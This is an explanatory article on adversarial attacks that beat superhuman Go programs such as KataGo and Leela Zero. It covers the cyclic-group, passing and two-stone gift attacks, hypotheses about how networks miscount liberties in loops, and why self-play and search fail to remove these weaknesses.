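Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without further training, on two other open-source programs that learned by self-play. It won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 steps of search per move, and 8 of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits. At those settings both programs are probably stronger than any human, so an ordinary player of the adversary's rank would expect to win no games. FAR AI's *Transfer* lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, those scores mean the adversary owned all 361 points of the board. The researchers had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero kept playing until it had no stones or territory left.

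The adversary's low win rates are weak evidence that these programs judge large loops well, because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies and so prepared for moves that its new opponents did not make. Pelrine could adapt, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and one game at 100,000 visits. Other people have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai, and Tencent's FineArt. These programs have different weights from KataGo and learned from different games, so an accident in KataGo's training run cannot fully explain the weakness.

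## How the network judges whether a large group is safe

Wu knew about the weakness before anyone trained an adversary. In RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls testing positions with large cyclic groups in 2020 or 2021 on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, another program trained by self-play. They all made the same misjudgements as KataGo. Each used a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, and Wu thinks the misjudgements come from how such a network moves information across the board.

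### How information crosses the board

A convolutional network processes the board in layers. Each layer is made up of channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per point. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 256 channels. To calculate the next layer at a given point, the network takes the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. It uses the same weights everywhere on the board, but each layer has its own, so the network must learn each step of a twenty-layer calculation separately.

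This operation never connects distant points directly. After one layer, the numbers at a point can depend on stones one point away, and after two layers, on stones two points away. Haoxing Du (2023) explains in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* that information in Leela Zero's network travels at most two points per block, because each of its 40 blocks has two such operations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) shows the effect of the same limit in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for several board games. Early in that network, one set of numbers tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later layers.

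Forty blocks allow about 80 steps, and crossing a Go board takes only 18. But following a chain can take far more steps than crossing the board, because two stones of a winding chain may be close together on the board and dozens of steps apart along the chain. The network has to follow these connections to determine which liberties a stone has, since a liberty three points away doesn't help the stone if it belongs to another chain.

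As a shortcut for some information, certain blocks in KataGo's network also calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point. This helps with facts about the whole board, but an average does not show which chain a liberty belongs to.

KataGo also receives some liberty counts as input. Three of the 18 input maps Wu lists mark the stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out only the larger counts. Leela Zero's inputs contain just the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. In earlier experiments, Wu found that networks without liberty inputs handled small groups but had trouble with large, sprawling ones. Adding the counts seemed to stop them from missing a shortage of liberties.

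The inputs are not enough to judge whether a cyclic group is safe, because a capturing race is often decided while both sides have more than three liberties. Even an exact count of three liberties does not show whether the group has an eye or how many liberties the opposing group has.

### Wu's hypothesis

Wu suggests that the network adds up liberties along the chain. Some channels would carry a running count in one direction and others in the opposite direction. In his example, a count of three arrives at a stone from the east. The stone has a liberty to the north, so the count continues west as four. A count of one arrives from the west and continues east as two. The chain's total is the two arriving counts plus the stone's own liberty, here 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

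This method also works for chains with branches. Where two branches meet, the network adds their counts and passes on the sum. If the chain has no loop, only one route along it connects each liberty to each stone, so each liberty is counted once. A loop provides a second route, so the network can count the same liberty more than once, and the counts keep circulating because a loop has no end.

This invented example is much simpler than a real network. Twelve black stones, numbered 1 to 12, have four liberties, one each at stones 2, 5, 8 and 11. At each step, every running count moves to the next stone.

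Suppose first that the stones form a line. Stone 6 has no liberty of its own. It receives the liberties of stones 5 and 2 from the left and those of stones 8 and 11 from the right. After five steps its total is four, which is correct, and nothing more arrives.

If stone 12 is connected to stone 1, the line becomes a ring with the same four liberties. For six steps, stone 6 receives the same counts as it did in the line. At the seventh step, the liberty of stone 11 reaches it again, from the left. The counts keep going round the ring, so stone 6 receives all four liberties from each direction every twelve steps.

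| Steps | Count at stone 6, line | Count at stone 6, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 |

For a ring of n stones with L liberties, the count after t steps is about 2Lt/n. The count is one higher for stones that have a liberty of their own.

If these stones are in a capturing race against a white group with six liberties, and neither side has an eye or shares liberties with the other, Black has four liberties and loses, whoever moves first. The count for the line gives the right answer, but the count for the ring reaches eight after twelve steps, so Black appears to win even if White moves first. After 24 steps the count is 16 against six, and the black group looks completely safe.

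Stopping the count earlier would not solve this, because a network with a fixed number of layers has to handle both loops and lines. Six steps are right for this ring, but information needs eleven steps to cross a line of twelve stones. To count correctly, the network would need to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the loop a count had already covered. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that large loops are too rare in training to make it worthwhile.

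### Eyes and fighting liberties

The same mistake could do more damage with eyes. If a ring has only one real eye, a stone on the far side receives a count of one eye from each direction, for a total of two. In the training games, groups with two eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them. Having many liberties is weaker evidence of safety, because even ten cannot save a group with no eyes and no room to make them if all the surrounding enemy groups are alive.

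In a comment on Du's study, Wu advised researchers to look at eyes first. The network only has to count eyes up to two, whereas the liberties that matter in a fight are harder to define. If a group has two literal liberties but the attacker also needs a preparatory move, the capture takes three moves, so Wu would say the group has three "fighting liberties". This number can also depend on which enemy group it is racing against, and a ko may mean that no whole number fits. A network that plays well probably tracks something closer to fighting liberties than to the literal count.

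Wu also has a simpler version of the hypothesis, which luigi, another forum user, quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. In this version, the network counts eyes and liberties along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A large loop has no ends, so the network would count the same eyes and liberties two, three or four times.

A network that overcounts the eyes of a group containing a loop often still predicts correctly, by luck, that the group survives, because a loop can make a group safer. A false eye is a point that looks like an eye, but the stones around it are not all connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill it. In a loop, those stones may be connected around the loop, and then the false eye counts as a real one. Players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

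### Breaking the loop

A rival explanation is that the network mistakes the whole loop for one big eye and overlooks how strong the enemy stones inside are. A player put both explanations to Wu in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, and Wu ruled out the big-eye explanation. He had compared three kinds of position in which one side's stones enclose an enemy group. KataGo had trouble only with the kind in which the enclosing stones form an unbroken loop. In the other two, the enclosing stones don't link back to themselves, although the enemy group still can't get out.

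A crosscut can break a loop without opening the enclosure. It is a square of four stones with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so neither pair is connected. The crosscut breaks the black loop, but the white stones inside remain disconnected from those outside. If the network treated any enclosed area as an eye, it should misjudge these positions as well.

Wu looked mainly at the ownership prediction, because it shows a separate forecast for each group. He made one change at a time, such as adding a liberty, filling an eye or cutting a connection. According to his account in the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread, the large error appeared only when he added the connection that closed the loop. He tried this on many positions, but he doesn't say how many or give error rates.

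Wang and colleagues published three pairs of positions that test the same thing. They built the first pair by hand. Swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones completes or breaks the loop, but it doesn't change the score, the liberties of any stones, which groups are alive, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards completely differently. The second pair comes from a real game, and its boards differ in the colour of one stone, which changes the score by at most a point. The loop is dead in both pairs. In the third pair, which is based on a game against the adversary, the loop is alive, and the researchers opened it by moving one stone to an adjacent point.

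These pairs are good evidence that the loop itself matters. Neither the size of the group nor the difficulty of the position can explain the difference, and a correct count of liberties would give the same answer for both boards.

These edits are weaker evidence for overcounting. Large loops in ordinary games often survive, so a network might have learned to associate them with safety. It would then react to the edits in the same way without counting anything twice. Wu says the error always makes the cyclic group look more alive than it is, whichever side owns it, but both explanations predict that.

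KataGo's win-rate estimate is too high when the loop is its own, and it neglects to defend. When the loop is the opponent's, KataGo may underestimate its own chances and miss a chance to kill it. One player in the same Online Go Server thread had seen KataGo start a complicated ko fight, or play elsewhere, when it could simply have killed the adversary's large group.

Wu later made a set of test positions and tracked KataGo's estimates on them while it trained on games with cyclic groups. In one subset, all the groups should have lived and the win rates should have been above 90%. Instead, the estimates were scattered, and many dropped partway through the training. Wu attributed the drops to the network learning too strongly that cyclic groups die. The network seems more likely to have overcorrected a general judgement about loops than to have learned to count more accurately. Many of the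 estimates also rose and fell together, which Wu thought might mean that a few shared concepts were changing.

### Small loops and gaps

Small loops do not cause the same trouble. Another player in the thread pointed out that a group with a single eye can easily contain a small loop, because the stones around the eye may form a ring. A solid clump of stones contains many such loops. Even a two-by-two block has two routes between diagonally opposite stones, so the simple counting rule should already fail there.

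Wu answers that a few layers are enough to process a small ring as a whole. Such rings are also extremely common, and the network has to recognise them anyway to determine whether a group has two eyes. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the network has learned many local corrections to the simple rule.

The literal version also has trouble explaining a loop with a gap. In the adversary's games, Wang and colleagues found KataGo misjudging a loop that was still missing one stone, and they suspect that the network treats such a group as closed. If so, the counts must be able to pass between stones that do not touch yet. That would be reasonable, because Go players also treat stones as connected when the opponent cannot stop them from connecting.

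Wu's experiments with small networks support a more basic part of the hypothesis, that the network passes information along a group. Years earlier, he had trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the whole board. When he gave them large groups with one or two eyes, their ownership predictions showed the stones near the eyes as alive but became less certain further along the same chain. Stones in a chain can only be captured together, so a correct prediction would have been the same for all of them. The drop in certainty shows how far information about the eyes had travelled. It does not show how a deeper network combines this information, or what happens when the chain forms a loop.

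### The channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also examined the network's activations, the numbers it calculates in the layers between input and output. They compared the KataGo network they had attacked with four earlier and four later versions. Only the two latest versions had trained on cyclic positions. All nine evaluated the positions without search.

On the cyclic position from the real game, the versions hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version gradually diverged from the others, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onward. The two versions that had trained on cyclic positions differed much more from the attacked network than a similar amount of ordinary training would explain.

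At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out. The researchers labelled the clearest M4 and K15, after their places in the plot. In these channels, the attacked network and the newest one differed at every point on the board.

Using only the attacked network, the researchers then compared its activations on the cyclic and edited boards. The same two channels stood out in all three pairs, though the difference was weaker where the group was alive. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual. Breaking the loop and training on loops therefore affect the same two channels.

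A running count should appear on the stones of the chain, but the M4 and K15 channels change across the whole board, so they may not be where the network counts. They could instead carry a later result, such as which side is ahead. KataGo's overall evaluation changes dramatically in the first two pairs, so any channel that reflects it would change too. The third pair is some evidence against this reading, because the group is safe on both boards and the channels still differ.

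Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause, since the differences between versions begin several layers earlier. They suggest trying interventions on the channels, but they only compared activations and did not change any.

### What a stronger test looks like

Du did intervene, in a study of how Leela Zero judges ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker threatens to capture on every move and the defender runs diagonally across the board. It normally ends with a capture at the edge, but if one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the defender can escape. That stone is called a ladder breaker. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with a breaker on one board in each pair and not on the other. Leela Zero's policy typically gave the chasing move a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

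To find out what caused the difference, Du used activation patching, which means running the network on the board without a breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the board with a breaker. If the output then changes to match that of the second board, the replaced activations carry the relevant information. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured on the logarithm of the probability. The next best channel produced 15.7%. On one example board, information from the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the move in question, and the network had made its judgement almost as soon as that information arrived.

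This result is only a partial explanation. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the full effect. Channel 118 also looked nearly the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. It detects something about the breaker's position, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder.

A researcher could use the same method to test the cyclic groups, by copying M4 and K15 from the board with the broken loop to the board with the intact one and checking whether KataGo's evaluation changes. If it did, the researcher could then trace those channels back and look for counts that grow as they go around the loop.

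Du listed liberty counting as an open problem and suggested that solving it might explain the attack. Two participants in a training programme for this kind of research started on it by studying how Leela Zero saves a group with one liberty left, but they made little progress.

In his comment on the study, Wu pointed to older reports of positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. He thought they suggested that these networks learn heuristics on top of heuristics rather than one general method. That doesn't fit well with the idea of a single count running around a loop. If he is right, "overcounting" may describe well how several heuristics fail together, but the network may not keep a single count.

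*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) breaks KataGo's value estimate down into the effects of combinations of stones. A fairly small number of combinations mattered, but most of them involved many stones. A closed loop would be such a combination, since it disappears if any one stone is missing.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, add stones at random points and measure how KataGo's ownership predictions change for different groups. If the predictions for two groups move together or in opposite directions, the groups' fates are linked. This method could be useful for studying cyclic groups, but Cerioli and colleagues treat KataGo's predictions as a measure of the position itself. They checked the predictions against Leela Zero to rule out a peculiarity of one program, but that check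 would not help with large cyclic groups, because Leela Zero has the same weakness. The professional games they study rarely contain such groups, so this probably has little effect on their results.

### How sure Wu is

RobertJasiek asked Wu how he could know, without examining the network's internals, that it has any concept of living groups, let alone which wrong generalisation it had learned. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" He said that some of his evidence came from a colleague's brief, unpublished look at KataGo's activations, but much of it came from watching how the network's output changed.

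Elsewhere he said he was more than 70% confident in a broad version of the account, in which the main cause is the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples, even if the details of the counting are wrong. He may well be less confident in the literal double count.

One critic on LessWrong doubted that the hypothesis could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu answered that this supports his view. If KataGo handles interior liberties well when there is no large loop, and fails when there is one, then interior liberties are not the difficulty. This is a good reply about the role of the loop, but it doesn't explain what the network calculates when a loop is present.

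The role of convolution may be the weakest part of this account. FAR AI's team tried networks that take in a larger area at each step, and the problem did not improve, but the result is hard to interpret because they trained these networks on old KataGo games instead of fresh self-play. The stronger evidence is that cyclic attacks also beat a professional-strength transformer, a type of network that can connect distant points directly. Passing counts from neighbour to neighbour may still explain how KataGo goes wrong, but networks without that restriction can also misjudge a large loop.

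## Why self-play leaves such errors in place

Like the convolutional programs, the transformer that lost to cyclic attacks learned by playing against itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who trained this transformer, concluded by elimination in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that self-play was a likely cause of the weakness. They left open the possibility that it comes from deep learning in general.

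Self-play probably contributes to these errors, partly because it rarely produces large loops. When it does, both players may misjudge them, and the result of the game then confirms the mistake. The proofs that self-play leads to unbeatable play also require conditions that no Go program meets.

### Large loops are rare

Wu estimates that large loops occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, excluding loops that are safe for some other reason. In professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators treat it as news. A rule for judging groups that ignores loops would therefore be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated one.

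Such loops may not seem rare enough to explain the error. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on at least 56.6 million games, so at a rate of one game in a thousand, as many as 57,000 of them could have contained a loop. Human amateurs learn to handle loops from far fewer examples.

Wu answers that the loops vary enormously. A loop may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The enemy group inside may be dead, unsettled or alive. The loop may be racing against an outside group, making eyes, or both. These options alone give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 kinds of loop. If the loop, the inside group and the outside group each have two to eight liberties, there are about 18,500 combinations, which leaves about three games for each.

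This is only a rough calculation, since some combinations are much more common than others. The network also wouldn't need to learn each one separately if it could apply what it has learned about ordinary capturing races. Such races vary just as much, but self-play explores them well. Wu thinks too little of this learning carries over to loops.

The best evidence that loops were rare in self-play comes from Wu's adding them to the training. From December 2022, well under 1% of KataGo's self-play games started with a cyclic group already on the board. Within two months, the network's estimates for many such positions had changed greatly and were still improving. Wu argues that loops must have been much rarer before, or the network would already have learned from them. But he had picked the first positions by hand, often using the same group with different numbers of liberties, so the network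 may have learned more from each than it would from a random loop. His estimate of one in a thousand also seems to rest on his impression of professional games, and he doesn't give a count from self-play.

Programs trained in a similar way misjudge other rare shapes too. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Ti-Rong Wu (not KataGo's author) and colleagues (2025) examined how a program that had learned from 2.5 million self-play games handled life-and-death problems. The program's search can prove that a group lives, so the network's judgments can be checked against a correct answer. In one problem, the network's value estimates were wrong for the first two moves and right from the third. In another, the solution involved sacrificing stones in the corner and capturing back. The policy gave 13% to the move that solved the problem and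 24% to a slower one, and one version of the search spent about 300,000 steps on the slower move. The researchers discussed only seven problems, several chosen for their unusual patterns, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are.

### When both players make the same mistake

If rarity were the only problem, the network would still learn about loops, but slowly. A mistake that both players share can do more harm, because it can make the training results wrong.

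Take an invented position in which a black ring of thirty stones has three liberties and can't gain any more. White can capture it in three moves and win the game. If White doesn't, Black wins. Both players are copies of one network, which rates the ring as alive and gives Black a 99% chance of winning. Filling the ring's liberties looks like a waste of moves, so the policy gives each of the three moves a probability of only 2%. If White plays straight from the policy and gets one chance at each move, the probability of a capture is

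0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or one game in 125,000. In all the other games, the ring is still on the board when both players pass. The scoring counts it as Black's, so Black wins, and the final board also matches the network's ownership prediction. Training on these games makes the network even more confident. As a forecast of self-play, its 99% is slightly too low. Against an opponent who knows about the three moves, Black always loses.

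This estimate comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and it exaggerates the effect. White would usually get more than one chance, and training games include some random moves. White's search would also find the capture once the ring had only one liberty left, so White would need to find only two of the moves by chance, which raises the probability to one in 2,500. Self-play is therefore most likely to confirm an error when the refutation takes several quiet moves that gain nothing until the end, as surrounding a large loop does.

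No published study counts how often self-play gives the wrong result for cyclic groups in KataGo's training games. Wang and colleagues did build a different position by hand in which self-play often gives the wrong result. Black can always win it by connecting the black groups whenever White threatens to separate them, and then capturing a large white group. People find this easy, but Black has to answer every threat over a long stretch of the game. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time, and each of those games, if used for training, would label a won position as lost.

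Researchers can measure such wrong results more systematically in games that computers have solved. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top left square loses. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs on each game, had them play 60 games against themselves, and checked the moves with an exact solver. They also trained a second version with some of the solver's best moves as extra training labels.

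The solver can also identify positions where the player to move loses under perfect play. Kong and colleagues counted how often that player won anyway because the opponent missed the winning line.

| Game | Best moves played, self-play only | Best moves played, with solver's labels | Lost positions later won, self-play only | Lost positions later won, with solver's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
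| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |

So self-play sometimes records wins for players who were losing. A rate of 14% may do little damage if the wrong results are spread evenly, because a network that averages them would still estimate a win rate of about 14% for the lost positions. The damage is much greater if the wrong results are concentrated in one kind of position, where nearly every result may be wrong. The overall rates don't show whether this happened, or whether a wrong result came from a mistake that both copies share or a slip by one of them.

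Better play sometimes came with more wrong results, probably because one late mistake by the winning side mislabels all the other side's earlier positions. In 9 × 10 Chomp, the version trained on self-play alone always made a mistake on its first move. In the games that still had a mistake, the solver's labels delayed the first one by about twelve moves on average, which left more earlier positions to mislabel.

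With the solver's labels, the program played perfectly on the 10 × 11 board in all 60 games from the normal starting position, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. A program can therefore play perfectly in the positions it normally reaches and still make mistakes elsewhere. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from two small games, but an adversary in Go takes advantage of the same weakness.

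### What the theory promises

Game theory has a measure of how much a player can lose to an opponent who knows their strategy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines exploitability as the average amount that each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the other player's strategy stays the same. For a Go program with a fixed strategy, this is

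exploitability = ½ (b₁ − s₁) + ½ (b₂ − s₂)

The program's win rates against itself are s₁ as Black and s₂ as White, and the best win rates any opponent could achieve against it are b₁ as Black and b₂ as White. If b₁ = s₁ and b₂ = s₂, neither side can gain by switching strategies, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In self-play, the two colours' win rates add up to 100%, so they average 50%. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3% of its games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits. If the adversary played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47.3 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

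Some idealised forms of self-play do reach an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both players' average play converges to an equilibrium.

The averaging matters because replying only to the opponent's latest strategy can produce an endless cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who does this goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but the average over time is a third of each, which nobody can exploit. *GARIP* (2026) reports that plain self-play with small learning steps also never converged in simple games of this kind, and that in rock-paper-scissors the strategy spiralled away from the equilibrium. Methods that hold each new strategy close to a reference strategy did much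 better.

Go should be easier in one respect, because both players see the whole board and a perfect player has no need to be unpredictable. A program that stored every position separately and tried every move often enough could work backwards from finished games to perfect play. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for this approach. Regularised learning, which constrains the strategy, has been proven to get close to equilibrium in a time polynomial in the number of positions. For Go, even a time proportional to that number would be far too long.

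A real program has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and self-play mostly shows it positions that its own moves tend to produce. To be unexploitable, it would also have to play well in every position an opponent can reach, including through moves it would never make itself. KataGo's training adds some variety, such as handicap games and random changes to the komi, but the opponent is still a copy of KataGo, which is unlikely to give up most of the board to surround a group it rates as safe.

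Some researchers thought this was too well known to need demonstrating. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who called the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable strategies "textbook level material". Wang's team replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. Both can be right, because the theory shows that self-play may leave weaknesses but doesn't predict that a superhuman program will lose 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

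The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat, so at least one large cycle, like those in rock-paper-scissors, remains at the top level of play. This conflicts with a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, that real games become more transitive as players get stronger, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should usually beat C. By that argument, cycles should occur mostly among weak players.

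The problem extends beyond KataGo. Wang and colleagues describe work in which Timbers and others trained a similar adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. This result supports the claim that self-play leaves exploitable weaknesses, but it does not support any particular explanation of how they survive. Self-play also keeps improving ordinary play. Husna and Müller cite a study of chess endgames in which Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, played more perfect moves after more training.

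### Passing too early

Two other weaknesses don't involve large loops. Wang and colleagues found the first before they found the cyclic attack, and it depends on how computers score a finished game.

Computer Go normally uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, a form of area scoring in which nobody removes dead stones. All stones still on the board after two passes count as alive, and an empty region scores only if it touches just one colour. KataGo's version differs only in removing enemy stones inside "pass-alive" territory, meaning territory that is safe even if its owner passes on every turn.

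The passing adversary takes a small corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo's territory is much larger. Human players would consider the scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The large empty regions touch both colours, so KataGo gets nothing for them. The corner contains no KataGo stones, so the adversary gets all of it and wins.

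This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary needed 20.4 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of what KataGo had used. Much simpler programs could win this way too. One that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games against the same network when KataGo was Black. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves anywhere on the board.

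Many Go players objected that this was a technicality. They pointed out that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use, and that its users would be annoyed if it insisted on capturing every dead stone. Several commenters on LessWrong thought KataGo had trained under different rules. One withdrew the objection after checking the definition of pass-alive. The white groups around the disputed territory didn't meet it, so KataGo would also have lost under its training rules.

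Wang and colleagues add that KataGo receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off its options for more human-like passing. Wu told them that games under these rules, or very similar ones, made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, depending on which differences count. So the network had seen the scoring method many times, but probably very few positions where an early pass loses a game that looks won.

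Wu confirmed that the network passes too early, but he couldn't reproduce the error when KataGo used even a tiny amount of search. The team had first reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with 64 visits. In repeat tests with more realistic settings, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits, 8% at 16, and none at 32 or more. Even the 88% required the adversary to simulate KataGo's search exactly. With its usual model of KataGo, which takes less compute, it won only 15% at 8 visits.

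The passing error is real by the standard KataGo was trained on, but it has little practical importance because most users run KataGo with far more search. One commenter argued that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search, and that making it more cautious about passing could weaken its play elsewhere.

Shared error is also a poor explanation here, and rarity seems a better one. Even the faster searches in KataGo's training use at least 100 visits, which should be enough for either side's search to find that a second pass ends the game. The search would rarely make the mistake, and the network could learn from the search if such positions came up often enough.

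The passing error helped reveal the more serious one. FAR AI's *Pass attack* describes how the adversary trained against the patched KataGo learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The patch is crude, since in a seki the patched program may have to play a move that loses its own stones because it can't pass. Wang and colleagues show a position that KataGo wins by 8.5 points without the patch and loses by 25.5 points with it.

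### Giving away two stones

The second weakness appeared in a network from December 2023, which had already trained on cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against it, starting from an early version of the cyclic adversary that did not yet rely on loops. The new adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 they consider enough for superhuman play. Its training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's. They call its method the gift attack.

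The trick relies on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. Its simplest form needs three points in a row, with a white stone on the middle one. Black stones surround the first two points on their other sides, and white stones surround the third.

1. KataGo, as White, plays on the first point. The two white stones now have one liberty left, the third point. This is the gift.
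2. Black plays on the third point and captures both stones.
3. White could now capture the black stone by playing in the middle again. But that would leave one white stone in the middle and the points on either side empty, exactly as before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black then plays in the middle, which connects the capturing stone to Black's group and turns the first point into an eye.

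If the previously dead black group already had one eye, it now has two, and White can no longer capture it. Without the gift, White could have played on the third point and prevented the second eye.

Positional superko forbids any repetition of the board, while situational superko forbids it only if the same player is also to move. Before the gift it was White's turn, and after White's recapture it would be Black's, so situational superko would allow the recapture. The choice of superko rule can therefore decide whether the group lives. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change with the superko setting.

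The network receives the setting as an input, along with a map of moves that superko currently forbids. But the map probably doesn't help at the moment of the gift, because superko doesn't forbid the recapture until Black has captured.

Wu says that the superko setting makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape is fairly common, but in ordinary games the moves usually come in a different order and giving up the two stones does no harm. He suspects that the network has generalised from these cases. If he is right, the network can still misjudge a shape that appears often in training, because the shape is rarely dangerous. However, giving up the stones doesn't help KataGo even when the recapture is legal, so this is a better explanation of why the network doesn't avoid the move than of why it plays it at all.

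FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. KataGo's win rate reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so repeatedly afterwards. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which a gift of two stones there would save its whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and the group came to life, although KataGo still seemed to be ahead. It did the same on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

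Pelrine learned to use the gift attack himself, but he won only when KataGo was limited to a single visit. For the attack to work, he had to avoid leaving KataGo any large threats, because these would have let it recapture legally, as in a ko. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't offer the stones. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged loop.

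### Ladders and the flying dagger

Go programs had known blind spots long before anyone trained an adversary. The best-known example is ladders, the diagonal chases that beginners learn early, which ELF OpenGo often got wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, programs of this type make such mistakes even with thousands of visits per move, although the problem is worse early in training and with less search.

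Programs can misjudge ladders in both directions, as they can cyclic groups. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* pointed out that a program may start a ladder that doesn't work or try to escape from one that does.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether networks learn to recognise ladders. The researchers froze a trained network and added one output to predict, from the network's existing calculations, whether the chased stones would escape. They used about 1.66 million examples from games on the Tygem server, half of them successful escapes. The results agreed with the earlier finding that AlphaZero-style programs have trouble fully recognising ladders.

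Rarity is a less convincing explanation for errors with ladders, because ladders are a basic part of the game. The difficulty seems to come more from the length of the chase, which can take dozens of moves and depend on one stone on the far side of the board. KataGo avoids the problem with ordinary code that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. Its developer could add this code because they knew about the weakness and a simple program could handle it.

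The "flying dagger" fits the rarity argument better. This corner opening, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, starts when one player invades under a corner stone. Some variations require unusual moves, and a player who misses one is at a serious disadvantage. *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), a forum post about exploring the opening with a specially trained AI, describes some lines as complete blind spots even for AI programs.

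Wu had also noticed more general weaknesses. Jane Street's blog post *Updates and a New Run* lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes as two known weaknesses of Go programs. It also describes an experiment in which KataGo learned to analyse a famously difficult Go problem. About 70% of the training games started from positions in that problem, partly because it wasn't clear that KataGo could learn it otherwise.

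To train KataGo on the flying dagger, Wu started some self-play games from outside positions and made the search explore certain surprising moves more. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the KataGo release notes for the resulting networks, explains that such positions can be very different from any the program would reach by playing itself from an empty board. According to the notes, the new networks may be slightly weaker than the old ones in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom come up there. If so, a test based only on games between KataGo networks would favour the version that plays the flying dagger worse.

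## Why searching ahead often fails to correct the estimate

An error in the network does not have to lose the game, because the program reads ahead before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that in ordinary play, one older KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points when its search grows from 1,600 to 80,000 visits per move, a lead that wins about 99% of games. But the cyclic attack still works against much longer searches, because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the loop, both to choose which moves to examine and to rate the positions it reaches.

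### How the search chooses moves

At every position on its way down the tree, the search takes the move c with the highest score on this formula from Wu:

PUCT(c) = V(c) + k P(c) √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

- V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, for the player who is choosing. A certain win is +1 and a certain loss is −1, so a 99% win rate is +0.98 and an even game is 0.
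- P(c) is the prior, meaning the policy's probability for the move.
- N(c) is the number of visits that have already gone through the move.
- The total visits are the sum of N over all moves from this position.
- k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Wu used 1.1.

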